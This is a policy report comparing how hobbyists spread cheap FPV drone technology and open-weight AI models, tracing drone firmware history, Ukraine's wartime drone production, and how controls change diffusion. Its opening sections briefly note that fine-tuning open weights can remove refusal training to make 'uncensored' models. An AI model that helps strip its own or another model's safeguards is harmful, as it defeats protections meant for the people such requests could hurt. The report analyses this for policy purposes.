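# How hobbyists spread drone and open AI model capabilities, and what controls changed

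## What is being compared, and how a control's effect can be judged

Capability diffusion means that more people become able to do something in practice, at lower cost or with less skill. Hobbyists, meaning people who build or modify a technology mainly for interest or their own use, outside any employer's or state's programme, often contribute to it. Model aircraft builders worked out much of the design of the cheap racing drones that both armies in Ukraine now use as weapons. Users of downloadable AI models worked out how to run them on home computers and how to make "uncensored" versions that no longer refuse requests.

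This report examines what speeds or slows the spread of technologies that amateurs improve and that can also do harm. Governments have tried export controls on drone parts and drone registration. Websites that host AI models have written rules about what they will host, and some developers have taken precautions before releasing a model. To judge these controls, it helps to know what drones and AI models consist of and how each gets from its maker to other people.

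### The drone and the model

An FPV (first-person-view) drone is a small aircraft, usually with four propellers, that a pilot flies while wearing goggles that show live video from its camera. Its frame holds the motors and a flight controller, a circuit board a few centimetres across that keeps the drone stable by adjusting the motors many times a second. The board's software, called firmware, is often open-source, such as Betaflight or ArduPilot, so anyone can read and change the code. A radio link carries the pilot's commands to the drone, a transmitter sends the video back, and a battery powers everything for only minutes. Shops sell these parts separately, so a builder who cannot get one maker's motor can usually fit another's.

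A language model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns a prompt into a reply. The developer sets these weights by training the model on a great deal of text. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them. Most developers also give the model refusal training, which teaches it to decline requests such as those for help with a weapon. Refusal training only adjusts the weights, so anyone who has the file can change the model's behaviour, including its refusals, by training it further on a smaller set of examples. This is known as fine-tuning.

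A model's size determines who can run it. The memory its weights take, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight. At 16 bits, or two bytes, a model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and at 4 bits, or half a byte, the same model takes 3.5 GB. Running a model needs roughly 20% more memory than the weights alone, according to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), which brings the totals to about 17 GB and a little over 4 GB. The 16-bit version is therefore too big for an ordinary laptop with 16 GB of memory, but the 4-bit version fits on a cheap one. Quantization also rounds every weight, because 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values while 16 bits can distinguish 65,536, so the model's answers may get worse.

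### Four steps from maker to user

Anyone may download Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model from Meta, but very few people can run it. Solaiman and colleagues calculate that it needs 810 GB of memory at 16 bits or 405 GB at 8 bits, and that even the 8-bit version requires at least $200,000 of graphics processors, not including servers. An 8-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek runs on a personal computer, though both companies have released their weights in the same sense. Solaiman and colleagues therefore separate release (whether a developer makes something available) from access (whether people can actually use it). Access depends on hardware, money, technical skill, and how useful the thing is once someone has it. A good interface can make up for a lack of skill, and they note that this is also true for malicious users.

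Drones show the same gap, since someone still has to build a working drone from a published design. Two easily overlooked kinds of work, adapting and packaging, come between the original technology and a stranger's use of it.

| Step | FPV drone | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Making | Firms produce motors, cameras and batteries; volunteers write firmware | A company trains a model and releases its weights |
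| Adapting | A builder combines or modifies parts for a new purpose | A hobbyist fine-tunes or quantizes the weights |
| Packaging | A shop sells the drone ready to fly, or a builder posts a parts list and a video | A redistributor, an account that republishes other people's models, uploads a ready-to-run file to a hosting site |
| Use | Someone flies it | Someone runs it |

Drones and open AI models differ most in what an adopter still has to do after copying the design. In *Free Innovation*, Eric von Hippel (2017) notes that a software design can be identical to the usable product, whereas the design of a physical object is a "recipe" that each adopter must still turn into a product at their own expense. Copying a model file is therefore enough to have the model, but someone who copies a drone design still has to obtain the parts, which customs officers can inspect.

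The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, bases a policy on this difference. He worries that private groups will convert civilian drones into weapons that choose their own targets. He sees no practical way to stop the code from spreading once someone has written it, so he would put the controls on the aircraft. Manufacturers would check who their customers are, install geofencing (software that stops or warns a drone near restricted places) and build in hardware kill switches.

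Training the largest AI models takes data centres that a government can find and count, so several laws set thresholds by the amount of computing used in training. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, argues that small open-weight models fall below such thresholds, and that people can then modify and run them without regulators seeing. If that is right, limits on computing affect the training of large models but hardly affect what hobbyists do with a model afterwards.

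### Von Hippel: users invent first, but mostly for themselves

Von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, has spent decades collecting cases in which users developed a product before any manufacturer sold it. In *Democratizing Innovation* (2005), he argues that users know their own needs in detail but that this knowledge is hard to pass on, while manufacturers want a design that will sell to many people. So "lead users", who run into a need ahead of the rest of the market, tend to build the first version themselves. In Hawaii in 1978, the windsurfer Larry Stanley began jumping on a board with footstraps because riders without them were flying off in mid-air and getting hurt. Within a day or two, others in his circle had fitted straps too. By 1998 more than a million people windsurfed, and a large share of the boards on sale had features that users had devised.

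Such inventors often give their work away because secrets leak, patents offer little protection in many fields, and sharing brings them improvements and reputation. Many also enjoy it. Von Hippel reports that, in surveys of six countries, tens of millions of people had developed products for their own use, over 90% of them unpaid and without trying to stop others from copying.

Trott, Van Der Duin and Hartmann (*Users as innovators*, 2013) think this literature overstates what users contribute. They cite earlier work finding that users did not develop the most radical innovations of the preceding 35 years. For drones and AI models, the objection seems right about making the underlying technology. No hobbyist trained Llama 3.1 405B, and lithium batteries came from corporate and university laboratories. The objection applies much less to adapting that technology, which may take only some spare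 parts and a few weekends.

Most user inventions never reach anyone else, and this finding gets less attention than the rest of the research even though it matters most for controls. *Market failure in the diffusion of consumer-developed innovations* (de Jong, von Hippel and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 2,048 people in Finland and identified 176 inventions for personal use. The inventors said 61% would have been useful to others, but only 19% had spread, whether through a company or from person to person. Inventors made no more effort to show their peers the valuable inventions than the useless ones, presumably because the benefit would go to strangers. *First adoption of consumer innovations* (de Jong, Gillert and Stock, 2018) surveyed 164 German inventors and found a similar pattern, except where the inventor was very willing to commercialize.

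These percentages do not apply to AI models. The Finnish inventions included a foldaway bathtub and a mould for extra-large hamburgers, only 6% were software, and about half the respondents came from unions and associations that the researchers chose because their members were likely to invent things. Uploading a model file also takes far less effort than explaining a physical invention. The mechanism does seem to apply, though. Packaging a solution for strangers is separate work from solving a problem for oneself, and many people who solve the problem never do that work.

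Inventions spread more often when their inventors belong to a collaborative community. In a study of Japanese inventors that von Hippel cites, peers adopted 48.5% of the inventions from community members and 13.3% of the rest. He suggests that collaborators want things of more general use, and that they have to document their work to coordinate, which leaves instructions outsiders can follow. An open-source firmware project produces this kind of documentation.

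Von Hippel regards the free spread of designs as good for society, with a few exceptions. One is "the design of dangerous goods", which he covers in half a sentence.

### Cronin: open innovation arms people outside the state

The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin wrote a book on this subject, *Power to the People*. In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, a short summary of her argument, she contrasts closed and open periods of technological change. For most of the twentieth century, states could restrict technologies such as nuclear weapons and radar because building them took capital, rare expertise and secrecy. Today's digital technologies spread through ordinary commerce, and their users include hobbyists, professionals, semi-professional "prosumers" and regular consumers. In *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, Cronin (2020) stresses that people in open periods invent uses and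 combinations that the original makers never had in mind, some of them lethal.

Her main historical case is dynamite. Alfred Nobel tried to control its production and sale through patents and his own factories. Imitators mixed nitroglycerine with other stabilizers, eventually producing as many as 125 varieties, according to reviews of the book by Law, Avant and colleagues (2021) in *ISSF Roundtable XII-14*. Governments were slow to restrict any of them because railways and mines wanted them. Anarchists and nationalists found dynamite very suitable for bombs, although armies found it unsuitable for artillery.

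One of the reviewers, the political scientist Deborah Avant, objects that nearly all the features Cronin treats as warning signs (low cost, ease of use, portability) also make a technology useful, so careless regulation would block good uses along with bad ones. She adds that Cronin neglects harmful uses by states. Cronin fairly answers that her book is about non-state groups and does not assume that states are benign. The objection about shared features is harder to answer. Cronin wants a middle way between repression and laissez-faire, but in her reply she offers no rule for telling a buyer who wants a motor to lift a camera from one who wants it to lift a grenade.

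The argument is also partly a forecast, since Cronin concedes that most terrorist attacks still rely on familiar tools. Open technology does not favour terrorists in particular. Cronin (2023), in *Open Source Technology and Public-Private Innovation*, credits it with helping the Ukrainian state survive an invasion, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes similar practices reaching a rebel force fighting the military junta in Myanmar. Whether the spread of a capability did harm must therefore be judged separately from how far it spread.

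### Five measures of a control's effect

A control can slow diffusion without stopping it, and it can do so in several ways at once. Five measures cover most of what can change:

- Added cost is the extra money, time or effort that someone needs to get the same capability. A tariff on motors adds cost, and so does a missing download link.
- Delay is how much later people get the capability than they otherwise would have. A few months may be worth a lot if defenders use them.
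- Reach is the number of people who still get it, and what kind of people they are. Von Hippel argues that high prices shut out those without money, while poorly packaged free designs shut out those without technical skill. By the same logic, a control that raises prices will hardly trouble an army, and one that removes the easy-to-install version will hardly trouble a programmer.
- Quality is how well the thing works for those who do get it. A substitute radio may have a shorter range, and a model may lose some competence when someone strips out its refusals.
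- Displacement is the movement of the activity to another supplier, site or country after the control begins. Nobel's imitators are an early example.

A fall in one channel does not show a fall in diffusion, because activity may have moved to other channels, which is called displacement. Suppose a hosting site deletes a model that people were downloading 10,000 times a month, and downloads of the same model elsewhere rise by 7,000. Downloads from the site fall by 100%, but total downloads fall by only 30%, because the other 70% have been displaced. Calculating this requires a count of downloads elsewhere, which nobody can make when friends share the file privately. Trade figures have a similar weakness. Parts that no longer go directly to one country may arrive through its neighbour, and exports of parts may rise while exports of finished drones fall.

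A control's effect also depends on when it starts. Drones crash and wear out, so their users need a steady supply, and a control that comes late can still restrict it. Deleting a model file from a website leaves every earlier copy working. Those copies don't wear out, and each can be used to make more.

It is harder still to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the control, because costs change on their own. Kembery cites an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 13 months, so that training a model to a given standard takes half the computing. If a rule doubled the cost of that training, people would be paying the original price again after about eight months, and the rule would look useless, although without it they would be paying half as much. A registration rule can also get credit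 for a hobby's decline if the hobby happens to go out of fashion in the year the rule comes in.

Prices can help to separate these cases. If a control reduces supply, sales fall and prices rise, whereas fading interest tends to lower both. This test works for drone motors but not for free model files, which have no price. Researchers can also compare a controlled product or site with an uncontrolled one. But users often switch from the controlled one to the uncontrolled one, which inflates the latter's numbers and makes the control look more effective than it was.

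## How hobbyists built the cheap drone before 2022

Amateurs built the cheap drone largely from parts that other industries had already made cheap. In 2007 Chris Anderson, then editor-in-chief of *Wired*, tried to interest his children in science with a Lego robotics kit. According to the Linux Foundation's *Dronecode*, they ended up with a Lego autopilot and a working drone, at a time when drones were built mostly by aerospace companies for military use. That May Anderson started a website, DIY Drones, to find out what had changed. His answer, in an interview published by DroneLife (2014), was that the Lego drone's components were essentially smartphone parts.

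### Phone sensors and the first home-built autopilots

A quadcopter cannot glide or right itself, so its flight controller needs a gyroscope to measure how fast the aircraft is turning about each axis. It also needs an accelerometer, which can sense the direction of gravity, to find level. Software calculates an angle by adding up the gyroscope's readings, so small errors accumulate until "level" is several degrees off. An accelerometer doesn't drift like this, but vibration and hard turns disturb it. An autopilot therefore relies on the gyroscope over fractions of a second and uses the accelerometer to correct its estimate slowly. Phone makers bought these sensors for screen rotation and console makers bought them for motion controllers, in such large numbers that a sensor chip came to cost a few dollars.

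The best-known project to come out of DIY Drones was ArduPilot, an autopilot based on Arduino, a cheap programmable circuit board popular with hobbyists. *ArduPilot and other Arduino-based DIY Drones projects* (Mellis, 2008) described a $110 system that included GPS, though the project's own history dates the first board's release to May 2009. According to Make's *ArduPilot*, one early batch sold out in seven minutes, but the board could only navigate, and most planes also needed a $70 commercial stabilizer. Volunteers soon made the stabilizer unnecessary. ArduPilot's project history records a plane's first mission on motion sensors in December 2009 and a copter's first fully autonomous mission in April 2011. By October 2010, DIY Drones had nearly 12,000 members, and over 100 active developers were working on about a dozen projects, according to Robohub's *Robots Amateur UAVs* (2010).

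*How I Accidentally Kickstarted the Domestic Drone Boom* (Anderson, 2012) compares prices at two trade shows. At the 2011 Paris Air Show, defence contractors offered small unmanned helicopters for tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. At a hobby fair in Beijing in May 2012, companies such as Shenzhen's DJI sold drones "with the same capability", sometimes for less than $1,000, and amateurs shared designs for even cheaper ones. Anderson had his own drone company by then, and "the same capability" seems generous, since armies also pay for things like encrypted radios and training. But for putting a camera in the air, the contractors' helicopters cost at least ten times as much as a hobby drone under $1,000, and perhaps several hundred times as much.

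### From a games controller to Betaflight

The firmware in most FPV drones descends from the work of hobbyists who wanted to fly their aircraft by hand, unlike ArduPilot's developers, who wanted aircraft that could fly themselves. Around 2010 a French hobbyist, Alexandre Dubus, took motion sensors out of accessories for Nintendo's Wii console, wired them to an Arduino and wrote software called MultiWii. In a description preserved by MyRobotLab, Dubus called the result stable enough for FPV and any kind of acrobatics.

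Firmware of this kind repeats one calculation for each axis. It compares the turning speed that the pilot is asking for with the speed that the gyroscope measures, and calls the difference the error. It then changes the motor speeds by an amount that depends on three settings, P, I and D:

correction = P × error + I × (sum of past errors) + D × (rate of change of the error)

The P term reacts to the present error. The I term removes persistent error, such as the pull of an off-centre battery, and the D term damps the response so the drone doesn't overshoot and wobble. Motor vibration adds noise to the gyroscope readings, which the D term amplifies. Filters remove noise but add delay. A faster processor reduces this trade-off because it can repeat the calculation more often and run better filters.

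MultiWii ran on 8-bit processors, which were slow and had little memory. A developer known as timecop moved it to 32-bit processors and called the new version Baseflight. The earliest file dates in a surviving copy of the code, which a later project called Cleanflight inherited, are from February 2012. Another contributor, Dominic Clifton, fell out with timecop and in April 2014 was publishing Cleanflight as a fork, a separate version that starts from a copy of the existing code. Clifton wanted tidier code with automated tests, so that others could add features without breaking old ones. An early Betaflight README, inherited from Cleanflight, lists additions such as a flight recorder, a faster signal to the electronics that drive the motors, and in-flight tuning. It also lists supported boards from several makers, two of them priced at about $20 and $35.

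Cleanflight split in turn, into Betaflight and INAV. The programmer Paweł Spychalski recalls in QuadMeUp's *A brief history of a flight controller* that one developer, Boris B, wanted faster progress on small racing drones, while another wanted GPS navigation. Boris B's fork was called Betaflight because it was meant for testing new features before they went back into Cleanflight. Betaflight dates from July 2015, according to its own history. The navigation fork became INAV. Users moved to the forks, and by about 2018 Cleanflight had become a rebranded copy of Betaflight, and the project then ended.

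These quarrels did the hobby little harm because the code was open. A developer who left a project could take all of its code along, and pilots could load the new firmware onto boards they already owned. Open code also meant that no project leader could stop others from changing the software in ways the leader disliked.

### Racing and the design of the FPV drone

In October 2014 Hackaday's *Quadrotor Pod Racing* (2014) reported on a race in a forest at Argonay, France, where twenty pilots wearing goggles flew a 150-metre course at up to 50 km/h. Engadget's *Drone racing in the woods evokes more than a few Star Wars memories* (2014) noted that some of them had to retreat to a repair area with broken rotor blades. Most of the pilots interviewed for Smithsonian magazine's *Racing Drones*, about the 2016 season, had taken up the sport after seeing a video of a race through a French forest. Flight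 Safety Australia's *Drone Flyer Diaries* profiled Henry Corbell, a pilot in Canberra who was drawn in by a similar video.

A pilot steering between trees needs a drone that turns as soon as the stick moves. Racers therefore flew without the automatic levelling that makes a camera drone easy to fly, and preferred light frames, strong motors and firmware that responded quickly. They also accepted poor video because, according to Smithsonian magazine, they could not react in time if the picture was delayed by more than 20 milliseconds, and a sharper image would have taken longer than that. The fastest drones at the race its reporter attended flew at 80 miles an hour, or about 70 centimetres every 20 milliseconds.

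Racing drones also crashed often, and in one heat at that event none of the six finished. Racers needed drones they could afford to lose and could repair between heats by replacing a propeller or motor. A beginner's set cost about $500 in 2016. The Drone Racing League, a televised competition with $12 million of venture capital, had to supply around 500 drones for each event, its former technology chief Ryan Gury told Magill (2025) in *How Drone Racing Tech Became a Defense Game-Changer*.

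By the late 2010s, hobbyists in a large sport were refining a drone that was fast, agile and cheap enough to lose. Some people in the American military had noticed. The US Air Force sponsored MultiGP, one of the largest amateur leagues, and Gury's engineers trained Defense Department personnel on small drones as a sideline before founding a defence company around 2018.

Racing did little to improve range or endurance, because races are short and the pilot stands nearby. Small racing quadcopters typically flew for five to ten minutes. Hobbyists who wanted to fly farther worked on the radio link, and their most successful result was ExpressLRS, an open-source control link whose code repository dates from October 2018, according to Ecosyste.ms. Hackaday's *ExpressLRS* (2021) reported that by January 2021 the link could send up to 500 control messages a second with a delay as low as 5 milliseconds,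 and that a tester had flown a model flying wing out to 30 kilometres. Users can extend the range by sending fewer messages a second, because the link can then spend longer on each one, which makes a weak signal easier to pick out.

Hackaday pointed out that the 30-kilometre figure was not unusual for hobby radios. ExpressLRS stood out because it was open and people could install it on some FrSky and ImmersionRC radios they already owned. A reader commented that he had built ten receivers for less than €9 each in materials. Manufacturers then began selling ready-made ExpressLRS equipment.

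### Parts from many factories, skills from other pilots

Open firmware let a company enter the market by making a board that could run Betaflight, without writing its own flight software. Its customers could get much of their advice from other pilots. DIY Drones published its circuit-board design files along with its code, so competitors could copy the hardware too. ArduPilot's history records the first clone of one of its boards in November 2012. 3D Robotics, which Anderson and Jordi Muñoz had founded to sell such boards, was still releasing new versions of the original that year.

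Small firms grew out of the hobby. Flyduino began in 2011 by designing flight controllers with the MultiWii community, at first without commercial intent, according to its *About us* page. Larger sellers followed. Hackaday's *Multicopters And Their MultiWii Beginnings* (2015) reported that the retailer HobbyKing was offering cheap MultiWii boards. A reader replied that anyone would be mad to buy one, because HobbyKing also sold a 32-bit board for almost the same price and a rival sold a copy of it.

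Parts from different makers worked together because the hobby had settled on common mounting sizes, plugs and data formats. This let factories in China specialize in one component and sell it to hobbyists worldwide without a well-known brand. Factories and shops also had a reason to package what hobbyists devised, because crashes created demand for spare parts. Most of the inventors in de Jong and colleagues' study lacked such an incentive.

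Racing drones were harder to fly than camera drones, which hover by themselves when the pilot lets go of the sticks. A racing drone in manual mode keeps its tilt and soon hits something. Pilots learned from forum threads and YouTube, and Smithsonian magazine found that a leading racer would usually answer a stranger's message. Simulators helped even more with the basic movements. Programs such as Liftoff and VelociDrone work with the handheld transmitter a pilot uses outdoors, so a beginner can crash a hundred times in an evening at no cost. Beginners still had to practice, but they no longer needed an instructor or a flying club.

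### What hobbyists took from others

The history of the cheap drone supports Trott and colleagues' objection that users seldom produce the radical inventions. Almost every component began in a company or a university, and hobbyists were not the first to write an open autopilot. The Paparazzi project started in 2003, four years before DIY Drones, and researchers at France's civil aviation university later worked on it.

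| Element | Where it came from | What hobbyists added |
|---|---|---|
| Motion sensors | Chip makers supplying phones and consoles | Salvaged them, then wrote software to stabilize a drone with them |
| Processors | Commercial chip makers | Moved MultiWii from 8-bit to 32-bit chips |
| Long-range radio chips | The American company Semtech | Wrote the ExpressLRS link that runs on them |
| Kalman filter, a way to combine noisy sensor readings | Control theory of the 1960s | Built a version into ArduPilot in 2014 |
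| Pixhawk autopilot board | ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, with 3D Robotics | Ran ArduPilot on it and improved both |
| Ready-to-fly camera drones | DJI and other companies | Modified them |

Hobbyists still deserve much of the credit. They wrote the firmware that made small drones agile, found out by crashing which combinations of parts survived, and published their findings. Some of the work was paid. 3D Robotics funded ArduPilot developers directly until it cut jobs in March 2016, and Google paid students to contribute. ArduPilot survived the loss of 3D Robotics' funding because volunteers set up a non-profit organization that same month and continued the work.

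### The developers' position on weapons, and what a licence can do

ArduPilot's developers objected to armed drones well before 2022. ArduPilot's code of conduct (2018) bars development team members from knowingly helping to turn a vehicle into a weapon, modifying the software for that purpose or testing an armed vehicle, even when they are not representing the project. Maintainers can reject contributions and ban people who break the rules. However, the rules do not apply to people who download the software.

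In a forum thread, *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a developer wrote that the team had voted to keep out of weapons, but that it could do little beyond refusing support and publicity, and that fighters were using ArduPilot in numerous conflicts anyway. Another participant had always felt uneasy that the software could drop bags of flour or fruit on a target, because dropping a bomb poses the same problem. This illustrates Avant's point that useful features and dangerous ones are often identical. After Ukraine used ArduPilot in its June 2025 raid on Russian air bases, Jason Short, one of the software's first authors, wrote that he had "just wanted to create flying robots", according to ITC.ua's *The drones that destroyed the Russian planes were controlled by ArduPilot software*.

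Hardware makers have taken a similar position. iFlight (2023), a Chinese maker of FPV drones, condemned the use of its products in combat and told distributors not to supply customers in conflict zones. It conceded that it cannot influence what happens to a drone after sale.

MultiWii, Baseflight, ArduPilot and ExpressLRS all use version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone run the software for any purpose, including military ones. Its main condition is that anyone who passes on a modified version must offer the source code under the same terms. An army that modifies the firmware for its own drones and doesn't pass it on doesn't have to publish anything.

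Adding a ban on military use would be difficult. The Open Source Initiative's standard definition of open source rules out restrictions on fields of use, and the GPL lets recipients remove extra restrictions added to it. To change the licence, a project would need the agreement of everyone who owns copyright in the code, often hundreds of people. Even then, anyone could still use earlier versions under the old licence, and enforcing the ban would require suing a military.

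Hobbyists made one attempt to shut a person out by licence. Baseflight's README applies the GPL to everyone except a developer named "dominic clifton", who faces stricter terms. Clifton's Cleanflight still overtook Baseflight. Even the GPL's ordinary conditions were hard to enforce within the hobby. Spychalski recalls a racing firmware that was supposedly rewritten from scratch but turned out to contain open-source code.

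A ban that did restrict users would probably have pushed them to alternatives. PX4, which ETH Zurich developed for the Pixhawk, has a permissive licence that lets users keep their changes secret even when they sell the result. Refusing technical support is also a weak obstacle, at least for a state. KKrVA's *How software modifications affects drone warfare* describes how Russian developers have adapted open drone software themselves.

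An open-source project can defend its name more easily than its code. After an outsider applied to register "ExpressLRS" as a trademark in China and the United States in 2025, the project's developers formed a company and began registering the name themselves, according to ExpressLRS's *Protect Your Open-Source Project Before It's Too Late* (2025). A trademark would let them stop a weapons maker from selling a radio called ExpressLRS, but the maker could still legally sell the same radio, running the same code, under another name.

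## FPV drones in Ukraine, from volunteer workshops to mass production

Ukrainian volunteers were flying drones for the army long before they built any in large numbers. Zarembo and Csernatoni's *Civil Society as Arms Producer* (2024) traces the practice to Aerorozvidka, a group that formed on Facebook in 2014 and used drones for reconnaissance. By Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the army had approved only seven drone models. Civilians bought camera drones such as DJI's Mavic in ordinary shops and gave them to soldiers, and people began to call these gifts "dronations". But the army was losing thousands of drones a month, and foreign supplies could not keep up.

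### The racing drone becomes a weapon

In July 2022 Vladyslav Ovcharenko, fighting with Ukraine's 93rd Brigade, attached an explosive to a racing drone bought online and flew it into a hut with Russian soldiers inside. Euromaidan Press' *Inside Ukraine's secret FPV drone labs racing to stay ahead of Russia* treats this flight, which the brigade arranged for Swiss military correspondents, as the start of FPV warfare. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, in *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), dates the drones' arrival on the battlefield to 2023, when the army was short of artillery shells. FPV drones were probably first tried in 2022 and used regularly from 2023.

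Like drone racers, an army that loses a drone in every successful attack needs speed, agility and a low price. But racing drones required skilled pilots, while almost any soldier could quickly learn to fly a Mavic.

Soldiers often started by buying drones themselves. Oleh Huit bought his first drones in the summer of 2022 and organized their use within a platoon. In early 2023 he set up a separate strike company, which has since become the 427th Unmanned Systems Brigade, according to the President of Ukraine's website.

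### Workshops in kitchens and basements

Building these drones took little technical knowledge. Zarembo and Csernatoni describe people assembling them from imported parts and a ready-made scheme, without special equipment. One volunteer estimated that a home-built drone cost about 35% less than a finished one. A team in Ivano-Frankivsk was assembling fifteen a day by August 2023, and another in Ternopil, led by a fifteen-year-old, reportedly made thirty a month. In November 2023 a volunteer project put a free "Drone Engineer" course online. More than 9,000 people registered and over 1,200 finished it.

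These people built drones for the war effort, using parts and firmware that hobbyists had already made to work together. Most were not hobbyists themselves in the sense used here. *Ukraine's DIY drone makers are helping fighters on the front lines* (Beardsley, 2025) describes Andrii Yukhno, a former barista who runs a basement workshop in Kyiv called Klyn Drones, and one of his trainees, who used to do cross-stitch.

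Social Drone, a volunteer group in Kyiv, started in about autumn 2023 with three friends assembling five to ten camera-carrying drones a week for one army unit, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *On Ukraine's homefront, a DIY drone industry helps fill military's needs*. By November 2024 it had 1,200 volunteers and assembled about 700 drones a week. Its director of testing, Hennadii Mischevskyi, worked at his dining table. The group test-flew every drone, which Mischevskyi said mass producers did not always do.

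Output had risen at least seventyfold in little more than a year, but output per person had fallen. The three founders had each built roughly two or three drones a week, while the 1,200 volunteers averaged 0.6 a week. The group grew by finding many people who could each spare a little time, which took a lot of coordination for each drone. Tricky Drones in Odesa, with about a dozen volunteers and one paid employee, was making about 1,000 drones a month.

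Other makers turned into companies. Escadrone's founders, who came from finance, had donated $8,000 towards ten drones for the army, saw no results and decided to produce their own. Euromaidan Press reports that they put in $200,000, cut the cost of a drone from $800 to $340 and made 2,743 in August 2023. Most of their engineers were in their early twenties, and only one had an engineering degree. Charities provided much of the early demand. Zarembo and Csernatoni name an Odesa charity as the first customer, and an order from the blogger Serhiy Sternenko, who runs large fundraising campaigns, let Escadrone quadruple production.

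### Pilot schools and state contracts

The government's Army of Drones programme began on 1 July 2022 as a fundraising campaign to buy 200 reconnaissance drones and grew into the state's main drone policy. The government removed taxes on components and simplified contracts, and in 2023 it set aside 40 billion hryvnias for drones, according to Ukrinform's *More than 300 thousand UAVs contracted last year under 'Army of Drones'* (2024).

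The programme also addressed the shortage of pilots. The Christian Science Monitor's *War on a budget* reported that Ukraine had only a handful of drone schools in 2014, but that more than 30 belonged to the Army of Drones by December 2023. At a course in Kyiv, dozens of students practised on simulators before flying real drones between safety nets. Escadrone would not supply a unit until the unit's pilots had taken the company's course in theory and repairs. The charity Dignitas set up FPV training on a military base so that the army could continue it if the charity disappeared.

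Slow certification made it hard for small producers to sell to the state. Escadrone told Euromaidan Press that changing any parameter of an approved drone required new certification, which took three to four months. One model with a range of 5 kilometres was useless by the time it was approved, because the average range had risen to 15 kilometres. *Game of drones* (2025), an overview by the Warsaw research institute OSW, reports that new certification rules in December 2024 also lengthened procurement. The rules had a reasonable purpose, since Ukraine's drone forces were operating more than 250 models of very uneven quality. In mid-2025 the defence ministry opened DOT-Chain Defence, an online system that lets brigades order FPVs directly from selected manufacturers.

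By then, factories dominated production. OSW counts 41 new companies in Ukraine's aircraft industry in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024, with drones accounting for nearly all of the growth. The National Security and Defense Council said in January 2026 that more than 160 companies were making FPVs.

### National output and the volunteers' share

Ukrainian officials' totals may count drones the state has ordered, drones the army has received, or drones industry has made or could make. Some totals cover only FPVs and others cover every type. For 2023, the most useful figures come from Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, quoted in Ukrainska Pravda (2024). For 2024, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Rustem Umerov* (2024) gives a much lower number than President Volodymyr Zelensky gave at a press conference reported by Espreso (2025). *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain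 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (Hubina, 2025) gives the defence minister's total for deliveries that year. For 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports a figure from Zelensky, and RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026) reports an estimate by Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament.

| Year | Number of drones | What it counts | Source and date |
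|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Over 300,000 ordered, over 100,000 sent to the front | All types, excluding volunteers' deliveries | Ukrainska Pravda, February 2024 |
| 2024 | Over 1.5 million | FPVs made | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2024 |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | FPVs made | Espreso, 2025 |
| 2025 | 3 million | FPVs received by the armed forces | Hubina, December 2025 |
| 2026 | 10 million a year | All types made | Struck-Feshchenko, July 2026 |
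| 2026 | 8–9 million | FPVs made, estimate for the full year | RBC-Ukraine, November 2026 |

OSW's 2024 total of 2.2 million covers drones of all types, which may explain part of the disagreement for that year. Deliveries were lower still. According to Hubina's article, the 3 million FPVs delivered in 2025 were almost two and a half times the previous year's number, which implies about 1.2 million in 2024.

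Powers (2026) reports in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* that 2026 deliveries to the ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025, a rise of about 270% in deliveries rather than production. The agency supplied 2.4 million FPVs in 2025. If the same ratio held for FPVs over the whole year, it would supply nearly 8.9 million in 2026. This is fairly close to Firsov's estimate, though neither number is an official count.

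The volunteers' share depends on whether it includes drones they paid for or only those they built. According to Zarembo and Csernatoni, by 15 June 2023 the Army of Drones had supplied 12,531 drones of various types and one charity, the Serhiy Prytula Foundation, had supplied 8,498. The charity therefore supplied 40% of the combined total. Other charities were also buying drones, and the Army of Drones itself received donations, so private donors may well have paid for about half of the drones supplied through these channels by then.

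Volunteers built a much smaller share of the drones once factories had expanded. At 700 a week, Social Drone would make 36,400 drones a year, which is 2.4% of the defence ministry's figure for 2024 or 1.7% of Zelensky's. This overstates its share for 2024, because it reached 700 a week only towards the end of the year. Klyn Drones was making about 100 a month in April 2025, and Yukhno knew of at least 15 similar workshops in Kyiv. If Klyn and 15 others all produced at that rate, they made about 19,000 a year, or 0.6% of the FPVs that the armed forces received in 2025.

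In 2025, the procurement agency supplied 2.4 million of the 3 million FPVs, and DOT-Chain Defence supplied another 200,000. The remaining 400,000, or 13%, came from other channels, which may include other state bodies and units buying for themselves. If the total includes volunteer-built drones, volunteers made at most about 13% of it, and probably far less.

### Pilots, builders and jammers

Small workshops could change a drone faster than the state could approve one. Pilots told builders what had failed and sent back video, and the builders altered the next batch. Escadrone supplied about 100 units and said it knew each pilot. When jamming brought down nine out of ten drones in some areas, Escadrone tried other frequencies and had a fix within a month, while certification took three or four months.

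The same videos raised money. Klyn Drones showed its donors footage of successful strikes, and a fundraiser in Odesa told The Christian Science Monitor that donors responded most to footage of a drone hitting Russian soldiers. As a result, the drone attacks the public saw succeeded far more often than the ones the builders heard about.

Secrecy also limited what builders could learn from one another. Racing pilots had published their discoveries, but a Ukrainian team that solved a jamming problem had reason to keep quiet, because competitors and Russian engineers might use the solution. One small producer told Euromaidan Press that he often learned of another team's advance only by seeing its drones succeed where his had failed. Meeting in person was dangerous. In August 2023 Russian missiles hit a theatre in Chernihiv during a conference of drone makers, killing seven people and injuring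 148. Escadrone's founder nevertheless opposed a single standard drone, because once Russia learned to jam one, it could jam them all.

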